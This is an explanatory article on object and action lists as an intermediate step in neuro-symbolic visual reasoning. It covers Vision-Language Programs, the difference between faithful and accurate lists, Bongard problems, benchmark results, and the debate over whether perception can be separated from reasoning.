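# Object and Action Lists as a Way to Inspect Visual Reasoning, and Where They Mislead

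## What object and action lists are and what they promise to show

An object and action list is a structured text record of the objects, properties and actions that a computer system reports in an image. Some systems for visual reasoning (answering questions about pictures, or finding the rule that a set of pictures shares) first write such a list, then base their answer on it. A vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images and text and produces text, now usually writes the list.

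Take a photograph of a birthday cake with colored candles. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, give this list for such an image:

`[[birthday cake], [candles, colorful]]`

Each inner pair of brackets holds one object, with its name first and its properties after. Actions follow a similar format, with the verb first and the participants after, so a photograph of someone carrying a surfboard might yield:

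`[[holding, person, surfboard]]`

The words in a list come from a vocabulary, the set of object, property and action words that it may contain. An object can be visible and still be missing from the list. The supplement to *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2026) includes the VLM's instructions, which give an example where a table and a cup are in plain view and both nouns are in the vocabulary. The correct output is still an empty list, because neither object has a property from the vocabulary. A program that tests for "no table" would return true even though the table is there.

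An ordinary neural network gets from an image to an answer through numbers that nobody can read. If the system instead bases its answer on a list of objects and actions, a person can see which objects led to the answer and whether a mistake came from a wrong entry or a bad rule. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) claimed "full transparency to the reasoning process" for *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, an early system of this type. Whether that claim holds depends largely on how the system's parts fit together.

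### Three ways to decide from a list

Write *x* for the image and *g* for the extractor, the part that turns the image into a list. Write *f* for the decision rule, the program or model that turns the list into an answer *y*. Then

*y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) divides such systems in the same place, into a "concept extractor" and an "inference layer". The formula implies that if two images yield the same list, so that *g*(*x*₁) = *g*(*x*₂), a fixed rule *f* must give both the same answer, however different the images are. The list is therefore a bottleneck, and *f* cannot use any information about the image that the list leaves out. The formula puts no condition on *g*, which may be as opaque as any other neural network.

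In practice *f* can be code or another neural network, and the image does not always stay out of it.

In the *program design*, *f* is a short piece of code. For the cake, the system that Wüst and colleagues call Vision-Language Programs arrives at this rule:

`(and (exists_object (get_objects IMG) birthday cake) (exists_object (get_objects IMG) candles))`

The function `get_objects` calls the VLM and returns the list. `exists_object` checks whether a given word is in it, and `and` requires both checks to succeed. The program returns true for the list above and would return false if `candles` dropped out. It never uses the word `colorful`. All this follows from reading the code, without any experiment. So the design guarantees that the same list always produces the same answer, that nothing else about the image affects the answer, and that a reader can work out which entries mattered. (The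 VLM may still write a different list on a second run. The guarantee starts once the list exists.)

It does not guarantee a correct answer. Work on text puzzles has the same limit. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a word problem into a symbolic language and a deterministic solver computes the result. The reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful only if the translation is right. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) sets the same condition for its solver and warns that language models may make translation errors. For images, *g* is the translation that has to be right.

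In the *text-only design*, *f* is a language model that receives the list and no image. The same supplement describes such an experiment, in which a VLM gets the lists for a set of images, each labeled "Positive" or "Negative", and has to find the rule. It then answers yes or no for a new image from its list alone. The bottleneck is intact because pixels can influence the answer only through the list. But *f* is now a neural network too, and nobody can read off which entries determined its answer. It may fill gaps from general knowledge, such as inferring a beach from `surfboard`. It may state one rule and apply another. If it samples its output, it may also give different answers for the same list.

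In the *image-in-view design*, one model writes the list and still has the image as an input when it decides. The formula becomes *y* = *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)), so the list is no longer a bottleneck. For example, a common VLM prompt asks the model to describe the objects, their attributes and the actions in each picture, and then infer the rule. The design doesn't establish whether the description guided the answer or the answer came straight from the pixels. Its advantage is that the model can still use anything in the image that the list omits.

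### A true list and a list that matters

A list is *accurate* if its entries are true of the image, and *faithful* if the decision depends on the list, whether or not its entries are true. People often confuse the two. Someone can check accuracy by comparing the list with the image, and faithfulness by reading the program or, where *f* is a neural network, by an intervention (deliberately changing the list to see whether the answer changes).

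To see how the two can differ, suppose the question is whether someone in the photograph is carrying a surfboard. All four cells below have the same list, `[[holding, person, surfboard]]`.

| | The decision depends on the list (faithful) | The decision does not depend on the list (unfaithful) |
|---|---|---|
| **The list is true (accurate)** | A person carries a board up the beach. A program finds the entry and returns "yes", correctly. | A person carries a board up the beach. A model with the image in view answers "yes", correctly, and would still do so if someone deleted the entry. |
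| **The list is false (inaccurate)** | A person stands beside a board stuck in the sand. A program finds the entry and returns "yes", wrongly. | A person stands beside a board stuck in the sand. A model with the image in view writes the false entry, then answers "no" from the pixels, correctly. |

Three of the four answers are right, but only one of those three comes with a list that explains it. The list behind the wrong answer is false, but it caused the mistake, so anyone who compares it with the photograph will see what went wrong. That makes it more useful for debugging than the true list to its upper right, which did not affect the answer.

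A false but faithful list can also produce a correct answer. Marconato and colleagues describe a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Training on correct stops alone can leave the car with a `red_light` symbol that also switches on for pedestrians. The car then stops correctly for a pedestrian but gives a red light as the reason, even when there is no red light.

The literature does not consistently distinguish faithfulness from accuracy. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) reports a "faithfulness evaluation" of the written reasoning behind correct answers, with scores of 72% for an ordinary language model and 85% for a version with a logic solver. The evaluation checked whether the reasoning was correct, which this report calls accuracy. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large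 Language Models* (2026) instead calls a step faithful if it reflects what the model actually computed. Its annotation scheme includes the verdict "uncertain" for cases that the visible text cannot settle. This seems right, because a reader cannot tell from a list alone whether a neural network used it.

### Related terms

A *Bongard problem*, named after the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard, is a puzzle that asks for the rule separating a set of positive images from a set of negative ones, usually six of each. The solver infers the rule from these labeled images, called support images, and tests it on new ones, called query images. The original problems used abstract drawings, with rules such as "triangle above circle". Newer collections use photographs. In one problem, the rule is "carry surfboard" and the negative images show people surfing or standing near boards, so spotting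 a surfboard doesn't distinguish the two sets. Bongard problems suit the study of lists because the solver has to state a rule as well as give an answer.

A *scene graph* describes a picture as a network in which objects are nodes, attributes attach to the nodes, and relations such as "holding" or "left of" link them. It contains more information than an object and action list because each node stands for one particular object. If there are two people in the picture, the list entry `[holding, person, surfboard]` doesn't show which of them has the board. In an earlier version of their paper, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their system lacks explicit object representations and that this limits its handling of spatial relations.

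A *concept bottleneck model* is a classifier that works in two stages. It first predicts values for a set of named concepts, such as a bird's wing color and beak shape, and then predicts the class from those values alone. This is the same *f*(*g*(*x*)) structure, usually with a number for each concept where a list has a word. Because numbers can carry more detail than words, they can allow leakage, in which information reaches the decision through the concept values but is not part of what the concept names describe. Some recent versions use a VLM to predict from the concepts. *Self Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision Language Critics* (2025) notes that writing concepts by hand takes a lot of labor and that concepts written by language models can be inaccurate.

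### From CLEVR to ordinary photographs

The idea is older than VLMs. Its first clear successes came on CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered images of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with questions that a program generates from 90 templates. Yi and colleagues' 2018 system was a program design in the strict sense. One network found the objects and recorded each one's shape, size, color, material and position. Another translated the question into a sequence of operations, which ordinary Python code ran on the record. The system answered 99.8% of questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. The record took up less than 100 bytes per image, while systems that kept the image or its neural features needed at least 20,000. It could be that small because CLEVR scenes contain little to ask about.

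A year later came a system that needed far less labeling. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, trained theirs on images, questions and answers, with no labels for the objects' attributes. It reached 98.9% on CLEVR with a tenth of the training images and 99.2% with all of them. Its entries were soft. The probability that an object is a cube was

Pr[cube] = σ((*s* − γ)/τ),

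where *s* measures how close the object's shape features lie to a learned vector for "cube", γ and τ are constants, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Each operation then passed such probabilities to the next.

The traces from this system show the appeal of the approach. One question asked for the color of the big box to the left of the blue metal cylinder. Execution stopped at the first operation, with a message that no such object existed. Mao and colleagues looked up the stored attributes and found that the extractor had recorded the cylinder as rubber. In another case, on a real photograph, the trace showed that the program had picked out a dish instead of the cake, an error that could not be seen from the answer alone because the answer was right.

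Readable records from the same generation of systems could also hide errors. Yi and colleagues trained their system on scenes in which cubes came in four colors and cylinders in four others, then tested it on scenes with the colors swapped. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%. The extractor had learned to infer shape from color, so it recorded the wrong shapes, and the code used them as given. Adding a separate shape network that received only grayscale images raised accuracy on the swapped scenes to 98.4%. The split between *g* and *f* made this repair simple but had not prevented the error.

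Both systems depended on a fixed set of objects and concepts. Yi and colleagues trained their detector on 4,000 rendered images with complete labels, and it sorted objects into 48 classes: every combination of three shapes, two materials and eight colors. Mao and colleagues also pretrained their detector on CLEVR-style images, started with a known set of concept words, and left events and activities to future work. Both teams did limited tests beyond CLEVR, using scenes from the game Minecraft with 12 kinds of object. Mao and colleagues also tried a set of photographs, where their system did about as well as ordinary neural baselines. Recognizing a new kind of object required new training, and Yi and colleagues conceded that generalizing to "truly novel situations" remained a challenge.

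GQA is a benchmark of multi-step questions about real images. Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, gave a logic-based system the correct scene graphs for GQA, and it answered 96% of the questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Visual Reasoning via Induced Symbolic Space*, instead extracted concepts from the images. On CLEVR, a neural reasoner using only these concepts scored 97.9%, against 98.6% with the full visual features. On GQA the figures were 54.2% and 55.6%, so replacing features with concepts lowered accuracy only slightly on both benchmarks. The much larger gap on GQA, between roughly 55% and 96%, is between different systems, but it suggests that the weakness lies much more in perception than in reasoning. Wang and colleagues also found that real objects, unlike CLEVR's, do not fit exclusive categories. A sky can be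 both gray and blue, and blue can be light or dark.

Pretrained VLMs removed the need to build a detector for each domain. Because they have learned from huge collections of images and text, they can name candles, surfboards and lighthouses, and actions such as holding and walking, without further training. The vocabulary no longer has to be fixed, since in the system of Wüst and colleagues the VLM proposes words for each task from its images. But the output is harder to check than it was on CLEVR, where the rendering software recorded the true contents of every scene. Mao and colleagues could compare their extractor's output with that record, and they reported about 99% accuracy on object properties. Ordinary photographs have no such record, and nobody can prepare one in advance when the vocabulary changes from task to task.

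## The case for lists: deciding by a program that reads them

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. For images, a neural network identifies what is in the image and a program uses that output to make the decision, because people can read, test and edit a program. Wüst and colleagues make this case for ordinary photographs with Vision-Language Programs, which they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026.

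A VLM looked at a set of positive photographs, which showed birthday cakes with candles, and a set of negative ones. It proposed the rule "All positive images contain a candle or candles." One of the negative images also contained candles, so the rule did not separate the two sets. The prompt that Wüst and colleagues use for direct tests of VLMs requires a rule that applies to no negative image and tells the model to confirm this, but nothing enforces these instructions. If the rule is written as a program, a computer can easily check it by running it on every labeled image and counting the errors.

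To apply a rule in English to a new photograph, someone also has to give the VLM the rule and the photograph and get a yes or no answer. What counts as following the rule depends on the VLM, so a person who has read the rule still doesn't know how the system will apply it. With a program, the text a person reads is the text the computer runs. Wüst and colleagues call such rules "executable and auditable" on their project page.

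Work from outside the group gives some support for keeping rules separate from perception. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) gave VLMs an image, logical rules about the objects in it, and a query to answer. Models fine-tuned end to end could reach high accuracy on images like those in training, but failed when the images looked different, even though the rules were the same. This fits the view that end-to-end training mixes up the rules with the appearance of the training images. It is not conclusive, because a model that failed to recognize the new objects would also get the answers wrong.

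### How the search finds a rule

Vision-Language Programs use program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits given examples, which here are the labeled support images. In earlier systems such as VisProg and ViperGPT, a model instead writes a program to answer a particular question posed in words. *Pix2Code* (2024), an earlier system from the same group, searched for programs over extracted objects, each with a bounding box and attributes. Unlike Vision-Language Programs, it needed an object detector built for its domain.

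The VLM first looks at the images for the task and proposes a vocabulary. The prompts specify 10 objects, 5 properties and 10 actions for Bongard-HOI, a dataset of people interacting with objects, and 10 objects, 10 properties and no actions for CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset of rendered shapes. They also tell the VLM to favor objects that appear in only some of the images, and specific names ("bicycle" rather than "vehicle"). In the birthday task, the proposals include `birthday cake`, `candles`, `colorful`, `lit`, `blow` and `burn`. The VLM doesn't always propose the words needed to state the rule, and it did so least often on the dataset with the most abstract rules.

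Next, the VLM fills in the lists, one image at a time. `get_objects` passes it the image with the object and property words, and `get_actions` passes it the image with the action and object words. The system stores the results before the search begins, so testing a program on an image only requires looking things up in a stored list. A Bongard problem with 12 support images therefore takes 24 VLM calls at this stage, however many programs the search tries.

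A *typed grammar* determines which programs are possible. Every function has a type, which states what it takes and what it returns:

| Function | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| `get_objects` | image | list |
| `get_actions` | image | list |
| `exists_object` | list, object word | true or false |
| `exists_object_with_property` | list, object word, property word | true or false |
| `exists_action_with_object` | list, action word, object word | true or false |
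| `count_object_in_img` | list, object word | number |
| `and`, `or` | two true-or-false values | true or false |
| `gt?`, `eq?` | two numbers | true or false |

These types translate directly into rules for building programs. Because `exists_object` takes a list and an object word and returns true or false, the grammar contains the rule

bool → `exists_object`(list, object),

where "bool" stands for a true-or-false value. Each word in the vocabulary adds a rule of its own, such as object → `birthday cake`. A program has to classify an image, so every derivation starts from bool and replaces types until none are left:

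1. bool
2. `and`(bool, bool)
3. `and`(`exists_object`(list, object), bool)
4. `and`(`exists_object`(`get_objects`(IMG), `birthday cake`), bool)
5. `and`(`exists_object`(`get_objects`(IMG), `birthday cake`), `exists_object`(`get_objects`(IMG), `candles`))

Any program built this way will run. Counting cakes yields a number, so the grammar allows a count only inside a comparison such as "more than 2". The grammar also limits what a rule can express. The original functions cannot express that one object is above another, so the authors had to add spatial functions. They also adjusted the set of functions to each dataset, and counting is available on only two of the five.

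Even a small vocabulary allows many programs. With 10 objects, 5 properties and 10 actions, there are 175 simple tests: 10 for an object, 5 for a property, 50 for an object with a property, 10 for an action and 100 for an action with an object. Joining any two of them with `and` or `or` gives 30,450 programs. There are only 2¹² = 4,096 ways to sort 12 images into yes and no, so many of these programs must give identical answers on the support images. The system needs a way to choose among them and a sensible order for trying them.

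For this it gives each word *e* a weight:

*w*(*e*) = (*n*pos / *N*pos) · *n*pos / (*n*pos + *n*neg)

Here *N*pos is the number of positive images, and *n*pos and *n*neg count how often the word occurs in the positive and negative ones. The first factor is high if the word covers most of the positive images. The second is high if it seldom turns up in negative ones. With six positive images, the formula gives:

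| Positive images with the word | Negative images with the word | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6/6 · 6/7 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 3 | 6/6 · 6/9 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 4/6 · 4/4 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 · 1/2 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 6 | fixed minimum | 0.01 |

The last row shows a bias in the formula. A word that occurs in every negative image and no positive one gets the lowest possible weight, even though putting `not` in front of it separates the sets perfectly. The search can still reach such a rule, but it does so later.

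In the 2025 preprint, Wüst and colleagues treated these weights as probabilities. The conference version leaves them unnormalized, because normalizing within each type would penalize types with more words. For example, ten equally useful object words would get 0.1 each, while five equally useful property words would get 0.2 each. Using these weights instead of equal weights for all words made little difference, changing the five models' average accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.1 points.

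The search usually has a time limit of 10 seconds. It expands partial programs from the top down, taking those with higher weights first. It ranks finished programs by their accuracy on the support images and breaks ties by prior weight *W*(*p*), the product of the weights of all the grammar rules used to build program *p*.

Suppose that `birthday cake` is on all six positive lists and one negative list, that `candles` is on all six positive lists and three other negative lists, and that all the functions carry the same weight, so that only the words matter. Three of the candidates then compare as follows:

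| Program tests for | Correct on 12 support images | Product of word weights |
|---|---|---|
| `birthday cake` | 11 | 0.86 |
| `candles` | 9 | 0.67 |
| `birthday cake` and `candles` | 12 | 0.57 |

The third program wins despite having the lowest weight, because it is the only one that gets every image right. The second row corresponds to the rule that the VLM proposed in English. If two programs had both scored 12, the one with the higher weight would have won. Each extra word multiplies the weight by a number no greater than one, so ties tend to go to the shorter program.

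In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026), a language model writes the classifier as a Python program. If the program crashes or misclassifies examples, the model receives the error message or the number of mistakes and writes a repaired version. Python can express far more than a small grammar. However, Python programs can be long and hard to follow, while a rule such as the cake program takes seconds to read.

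*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) keeps the search over a grammar but changes the extractor. It uses Zendo, a game about finding the hidden rule behind structures built from small pieces. A purpose-built vision model writes one record per piece, with links that show which pieces touch or point at each other. Unlike the lists in Vision-Language Programs, these records can express relations between particular objects. However, the vision model had to learn from synthetic images made for this one game.

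The grammar is also easy to extend. When *COCOLogic-V2* (2026) applied Vision-Language Programs to a new set of logical tasks, it added a function, `addb`, that adds a true-or-false value to a number, so that a program can count how many of several statements are true. It also allowed deeper programs and gave the search 300 seconds.

### One photograph from start to finish

Once the search has chosen a program, the system runs it on the query images. For a photograph of a dinner table with lit candles and no cake, the cake program works like this:

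1. `get_objects` sends the photograph to the VLM with the object and property words for the task. The VLM might return `[[candles, lit]]`.
2. The first `exists_object` looks for `birthday cake` in the list and returns false.
3. The second `exists_object` looks for `candles` and returns true.
4. `and` receives one false value and returns false, so the system labels the photograph negative.

A VLM applying its own rule about candles should accept this photograph, if it follows the rule as written.

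A reader can inspect every intermediate value. Suppose the next photograph shows a cake with colored candles, and the VLM leaves the cake off the list because the cake has no property from the vocabulary. The program then returns false, even though the photograph plainly shows a birthday cake. A reader would see that step 2 failed, look at the list, and find the cake missing, so they would know to correct the list rather than the rule.

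### Results on five datasets

Wüst and colleagues tested the method with five openly available VLMs, all from 2025: two sizes of InternVL3 (8 and 14 billion parameters), Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Each model served as its own baseline, in which it saw all the labeled images for a task at once, stated a rule in words, and then judged each query image by that rule.

The datasets differ greatly in size and kind:

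- **Bongard-HOI** has 166 rules about people and objects, such as "carry surfboard".
- **Bongard-OpenWorld** has 200 tasks with freer concepts, such as "lighthouse by sea".
- **Bongard-RWR** has 60 abstract rules from the original Bongard problems, illustrated with photographs. One is "round objects".
- **COCOLogic** gave 10 tasks with logical rules, such as a dog or a car but not both.
- **CLEVR-Hans3** gave 3 tasks on rendered shapes, such as a small metal cube and a small metal sphere.

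Each Bongard task comes with 12 support images, and each of the other tasks with 20. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative query images, so guessing gives about 50%. The table shows averages over three runs, with the change on each dataset in percentage points.

| Model | Average, baseline → program | HOI | OpenWorld | RWR | COCOLogic | CLEVR-Hans3 |
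|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 57.4 → 70.9 | +17.2 | +8.3 | +6.7 | +9.5 | +26.1 |
| InternVL3-14B | 61.5 → 68.3 | +7.4 | +2.2 | +1.4 | −1.7 | +25.0 |
| Kimi-VL | 58.5 → 65.5 | +9.6 | +0.8 | +6.1 | −7.8 | +26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.1 → 69.5 | +3.6 | −3.3 | −0.5 | +7.3 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.4 → 68.9 | +5.5 | −2.2 | +2.5 | +5.2 | +16.1 |

Every model improved on average, by 5.5 to 13.5 points. But the gains were largest on CLEVR-Hans3, and the average gives each dataset equal weight, so its 3 tasks count as much as the 200 in Bongard-OpenWorld. Without CLEVR-Hans3, the average gains range from 1.8 to 10.4 points, and four of the five models gain less than 3. Only InternVL3-8B improves by a wide margin on photographs.

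On CLEVR-Hans3, all five baselines scored between 46% and 50%, no better than guessing, while the programs scored between 66% and 86%. Its rules combine several properties of several objects, in scenes that usually hold 5 to 10 objects, so a search that checks combinations one by one has a clear advantage. Bongard-HOI gives the best evidence that the method also helps on photographs, because it has 166 rules and all five models improved on it.

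Accuracy fell in 5 of the 25 combinations of model and dataset. Kimi-VL lost accuracy on COCOLogic at least partly because about 13% of its lists there were malformed. On Bongard-OpenWorld, where a baseline scored best, the authors attribute the result to labeling errors. For instance, the positive images for "wooden floor living room" include a dining area and a staircase. A search that scores programs by these labels will favor a program that accepts the staircase image, while a VLM may ignore such images and state the intended rule.

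That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Wüst and colleagues document four faulty tasks out of 200 and call the problem systematic, without counting how many tasks it affects. In two of the four, the errors they identify are in the query images. For "gift box pink ribbon", both query images show white ribbons, which makes the task meaningless for the baseline as well. Only errors in the support images could disadvantage the program in particular. The project page lists consistency under noisy labels as one of the method's strengths, but on these tasks that consistency leads the search to fit the wrong labels.

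Bongard-RWR shows the distance between a good example and a good average. In one task the positive images showed donuts, coins, clocks and wheels. Asked directly, Qwen3-VL came up with a rule about abundance, or large quantities of a single item. With the same model as extractor, the search found

`(exists_property (get_objects IMG) round)`

and classified both query images correctly. Across all 60 rules, however, the programs scored between 49% and 58%, so on most of these abstract concepts they did little better than guessing.

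The paper also reports the whole comparison with *greedy decoding*, in which a model always picks its most likely next word instead of sampling. The average gains were then between 7.7 and 10.6 points, so the overall advantage doesn't depend on lucky samples. Results for individual models and datasets are less stable. InternVL3-14B on COCOLogic went from a loss of 1.7 points with sampling to a gain of 10.6 with greedy decoding. COCOLogic has only 10 tasks, so a single result on it is weak evidence.

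Unlike the program, the baseline has to take in all the images together and find the rule without a search. A further test, in which VLMs were given only the lists, suggests that the search accounts for most of the gain.

Programs also became more accurate with more examples, while the baselines stagnated or declined. The authors raised the number of support images from 20 to 100 on the tasks with enough images: 67 rules from Bongard-HOI, 8 tasks from COCOLogic and the 3 from CLEVR-Hans3. The programs' rules also became more specific, naming the surfboard where earlier ones had tested only for `holding`. This makes sense because the program's extractor sees one image at a time, however many there are, and each new labeled image rules out some of the wrong programs. A VLM that takes in 100 images in one prompt probably gives each of them less attention, as the authors suggest.

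More search time did not reliably help. In a single run, the system did well on small time budgets and tended to overfit on larger ones, finding programs that fit the support images but did worse on new ones.

### Programs against reasoning models

A VLM can also improve its answer by reasoning at length in text first. If that worked as well as a program, readability would be the main reason left to use programs. Wüst and colleagues compared the two approaches on the datasets with the most complex logic, of which there were two. In the table, "thinking" means a version of the model trained to reason at length or, for GPT-5, the model at high reasoning effort. In the "program" rows, a version without extended reasoning writes the lists. Tokens are the word-sized pieces of text that a model processes.

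| System | COCOLogic accuracy | COCOLogic tokens | CLEVR-Hans3 accuracy | CLEVR-Hans3 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL, thinking | 52.2% | 106,446 | 30.0% | 46,941 |
| Kimi-VL, program | 68.3% | 43,958 | 83.3% | 6,584 |
| Qwen3-VL, thinking | 81.8% | 108,346 | 46.7% | 106,922 |
| Qwen3-VL, program | 78.8% | 22,341 | 68.3% | 5,052 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 78.5% | 115,813 | 65.0% | 98,046 |
| GPT-5, program | 81.8% | 17,404 | 68.3% | 8,058 |
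| GPT-5, low-effort thinking and program | 84.3% | 183,387 | 70.0% | 84,642 |

Programs were more accurate in five of the six direct comparisons, all except Qwen3-VL on COCOLogic. But each figure comes from a single run, and the margins for GPT-5, the strongest model, are very small. On CLEVR-Hans3, which has 60 query images (20 for each of 3 tasks), the program's lead with GPT-5 of 68.3% over 65.0% is 41 correct answers against 39. On COCOLogic, which has at most 200 query images, the lead is about six or seven correct answers. These results can't show that a program is more accurate than a strong reasoning model.

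Kimi-VL scored 30.0%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that many answers were missing or unusable, so the program's 53-point lead is probably weak evidence of the quality of the thinking model's rules.

The difference in cost is much clearer. The thinking models used from 2.4 to 21 times as many tokens as the programs. Time generally followed the same pattern: on CLEVR-Hans3, Qwen3-VL took 6,469 seconds with thinking and 357 with a program. Kimi-VL on COCOLogic was an exception, at 3,787 seconds with thinking and 4,604 with a program. Wüst and colleagues approximate the program's running time as

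*T* ≈ *t* · *N*img · *N*func + *B*,

where *t* is the time for one VLM call, *N*img the number of images, *N*func the number of VLM functions evaluated per image, and *B* the search budget. With *B* fixed at 10 seconds, nearly all the time goes into writing lists. The plain baseline is still far quicker than either approach, at 6 to 21 seconds per task, because it needs much less prompting.

The bottom row of the table shows that the two approaches can work together. When GPT-5 reasoned briefly while acting as the extractor, accuracy on COCOLogic rose to 84.3%, the highest in the comparison. On CLEVR-Hans3, the combination got one more image right than the ordinary program. However, the token savings largely disappeared, and on COCOLogic the combination used over 50% more tokens than GPT-5 thinking alone.

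Rough equality is already a good result for anyone who mainly wants to inspect the reasoning, because on these two datasets a short readable rule lost little or no accuracy compared with tens of thousands of tokens of free-form reasoning. The models tested were from 2025. Stronger reasoning might become more accurate than the programs, but a stronger VLM would presumably also write better lists.

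### Using the lists to find and fix faults

Separate stages should make it easier to tell which one has failed. *RuleForge* (2026) applies the same principle to a different kind of system. It trains a VLM to recover rules from example images and, separately, to turn a rule stated in words into a program that constructs both scenes that obey the rule and scenes that break it. The program-writing task doesn't use the example images, so errors in the program can't come from misreading them.

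Wüst and colleagues tried this kind of diagnosis twice, both times on CLEVR-Hans3. In the first case, with InternVL3, the programs seldom used size, although it matters for the rules in this dataset. The researchers found `small` and `large` in the vocabulary, so the VLM had proposed the right words. They then checked the lists and found that the VLM often left those words out when it described the objects. They suspected that size was hard to judge because it is relative.

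They fixed this by adding four functions that question the VLM directly. One asks it to answer yes or no to whether the image contains a given object, such as a cube, that is small compared with the other objects. Accuracy rose to 96%. The paper is inconsistent about which model reached this figure, because it identifies the problem in the 8-billion-parameter version but reports the result for the 14-billion one. The two models started at 74.4% and 73.3%, so the gain is about 22 points either way.

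This is a large gain from a small change, and the authors found it through the lists. A wrong answer alone would not have shown whether the VLM had failed to propose `small`, had proposed it but not used it, or had used it in a bad rule. But the repair bypasses the list. The new functions consult the image and return only yes or no, without recording which cube the VLM assessed or what it compared the cube with. The program is still readable, but this part of it gives a reader less evidence to check than a list entry would.

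In the second case, the rule was at fault. With Qwen3-VL as extractor, the search sometimes returned programs that used the colors `red` and `gold`. For one task, the true rule was "small metal cube and small metal sphere", but the search found a rule that amounts to "either there is a red object or there is no gold metal cylinder, but not both". This rule fitted 19 of the 20 support images. The authors noticed the colors in the program, checked the images, and concluded that the colors were a coincidence of the sample. They deleted the two words from the vocabulary and ran the search again. Accuracy rose by 13.3 points, or 8 of the 60 query images.

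The edit required no retraining, and it guarantees that a program cannot test for `red`, because the word is no longer in the vocabulary. Instructing a VLM to ignore color would not guarantee that it does. The program might still rely on another coincidence, such as a material or a shape, and somebody would have to read it again to find out.

Both demonstrations show that a readable intermediate step can lead to an effective repair, but they are weak evidence that it would do so for other people. The authors did the inspecting themselves, on three tasks, and tested no outside users. They knew the system thoroughly, and their scenes contained a few plain shapes, so comparing a list with its image was easy. They also measured the improvement on the same three tasks where they had found the faults, so it is unclear how well the edits would work on new tasks.

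They also knew the correct rules from the dataset, which an ordinary user would not. Some rules in CLEVR-Hans3 do involve color, so a program that tests for `red` is not suspicious in itself. A user with only 20 labeled images and a program that fits 19 of them would have to decide whether the color was a coincidence or what the labels were based on.

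## The objection that choosing the vocabulary does the hard work

One objection to object and action lists is that most of the reasoning happens before the list exists. In the birthday task, the search found its rule by joining `birthday cake` and `candles` with `and`. That was easy because the VLM had already put both on a short list of words worth recording. The plates, hands, wallpaper or number of people in a photograph of a birthday party could matter in a different puzzle. If the objection is right, a person who reads the list and the program sees only the easy part of the reasoning.

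### Whether perception can be separated from reasoning

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made this argument long before VLMs, in *High-level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*. By high-level perception they meant making sense of complex data at a conceptual level. They argued that nobody can separate it from the rest of thinking "even in principle", because the right description of a thing depends on what a person is doing with it. One of their examples was DNA. Comparing it to a zipper, say, makes its two strands important, while comparing it to a recipe makes the sequence important. They concluded that "no single, rigid representation" captures what goes on in people's heads in such cases (quoted in Moson, *Chapter 4 Salient Sentences*).

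One of their main targets was the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program that finds analogies. SME takes two descriptions, each a set of statements, and looks for a match that preserves the relations between things. With suitable statements about the solar system and the atom, it can match the planets to the electrons. Chalmers and colleagues objected that whoever wrote the statements had already done the difficult part. Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary* quotes their complaint that SME's performance is highly sensitive to many "somewhat arbitrary choices" in its input. They criticized BACON, a program for scientific discovery, on similar grounds. Kepler had to work out which of many kinds of data mattered, whereas BACON received the right data in a neat form.

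Chalmers and colleagues rejected in advance one possible defense of SME, that a separate module will one day turn raw situations into descriptions. An extractor that turns photographs into lists is such a module, so their argument applies to it too.

In *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998), Forbus, Gentner and colleagues defended their own program, SME. They agreed that perception and comparison influence each other but denied that this makes them inseparable. The lungs and the circulation also depend on each other, but physiologists have learned a great deal by studying them separately. Forbus and colleagues suggested that the processes that build descriptions take turns with those that use them.

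Forbus and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on drawings of figures with pronged "hands". People who compared an ambiguous figure with a three-pronged one said that both had three prongs, and those who compared it with a four-pronged one said that both had four. The comparison changed what people saw, as Chalmers and colleagues would expect. But separate processes could produce the same result. A first look might record only some bumps, the comparison would then suggest three prongs, and a second look would check whether the bumps fit. Forbus and colleagues offered this as a conjecture about vision, although one of them had simulated a similar process in a program that detects symmetry.

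They also criticized Copycat, the program that Chalmers and colleagues held up as a better model. Copycat solves puzzles such as "if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *aabbcc* become?" It builds its own description of the letters as it goes, and it can match related concepts, such as "successor" and "predecessor". However, its designers decided by hand which concepts could match and how easily. They also gave it strings of characters rather than images, so it did not have to perceive anything in the ordinary sense.

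Forbus and colleagues have the better argument in principle, because two processes can depend on each other and still be separate. But their answer relies on going back for a second look, and Vision-Language Programs doesn't do that. If the search finds no good rule, nothing prompts the VLM to propose other words. Wüst and colleagues did this step themselves when they deleted color words or added functions for size. The automatic part of the system is the kind of one-way sequence that Forbus and colleagues called a "straw man" when Chalmers and colleagues attacked it.

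### A new set of measurements for each Bongard problem

Bongard problems illustrate the difficulty because the relevant feature changes from one puzzle to the next. In problem 19, for example, the shapes on one side have a horizontal "neck" and those on the other side have a vertical one. Hardly anyone would think to record necks before seeing the puzzle.

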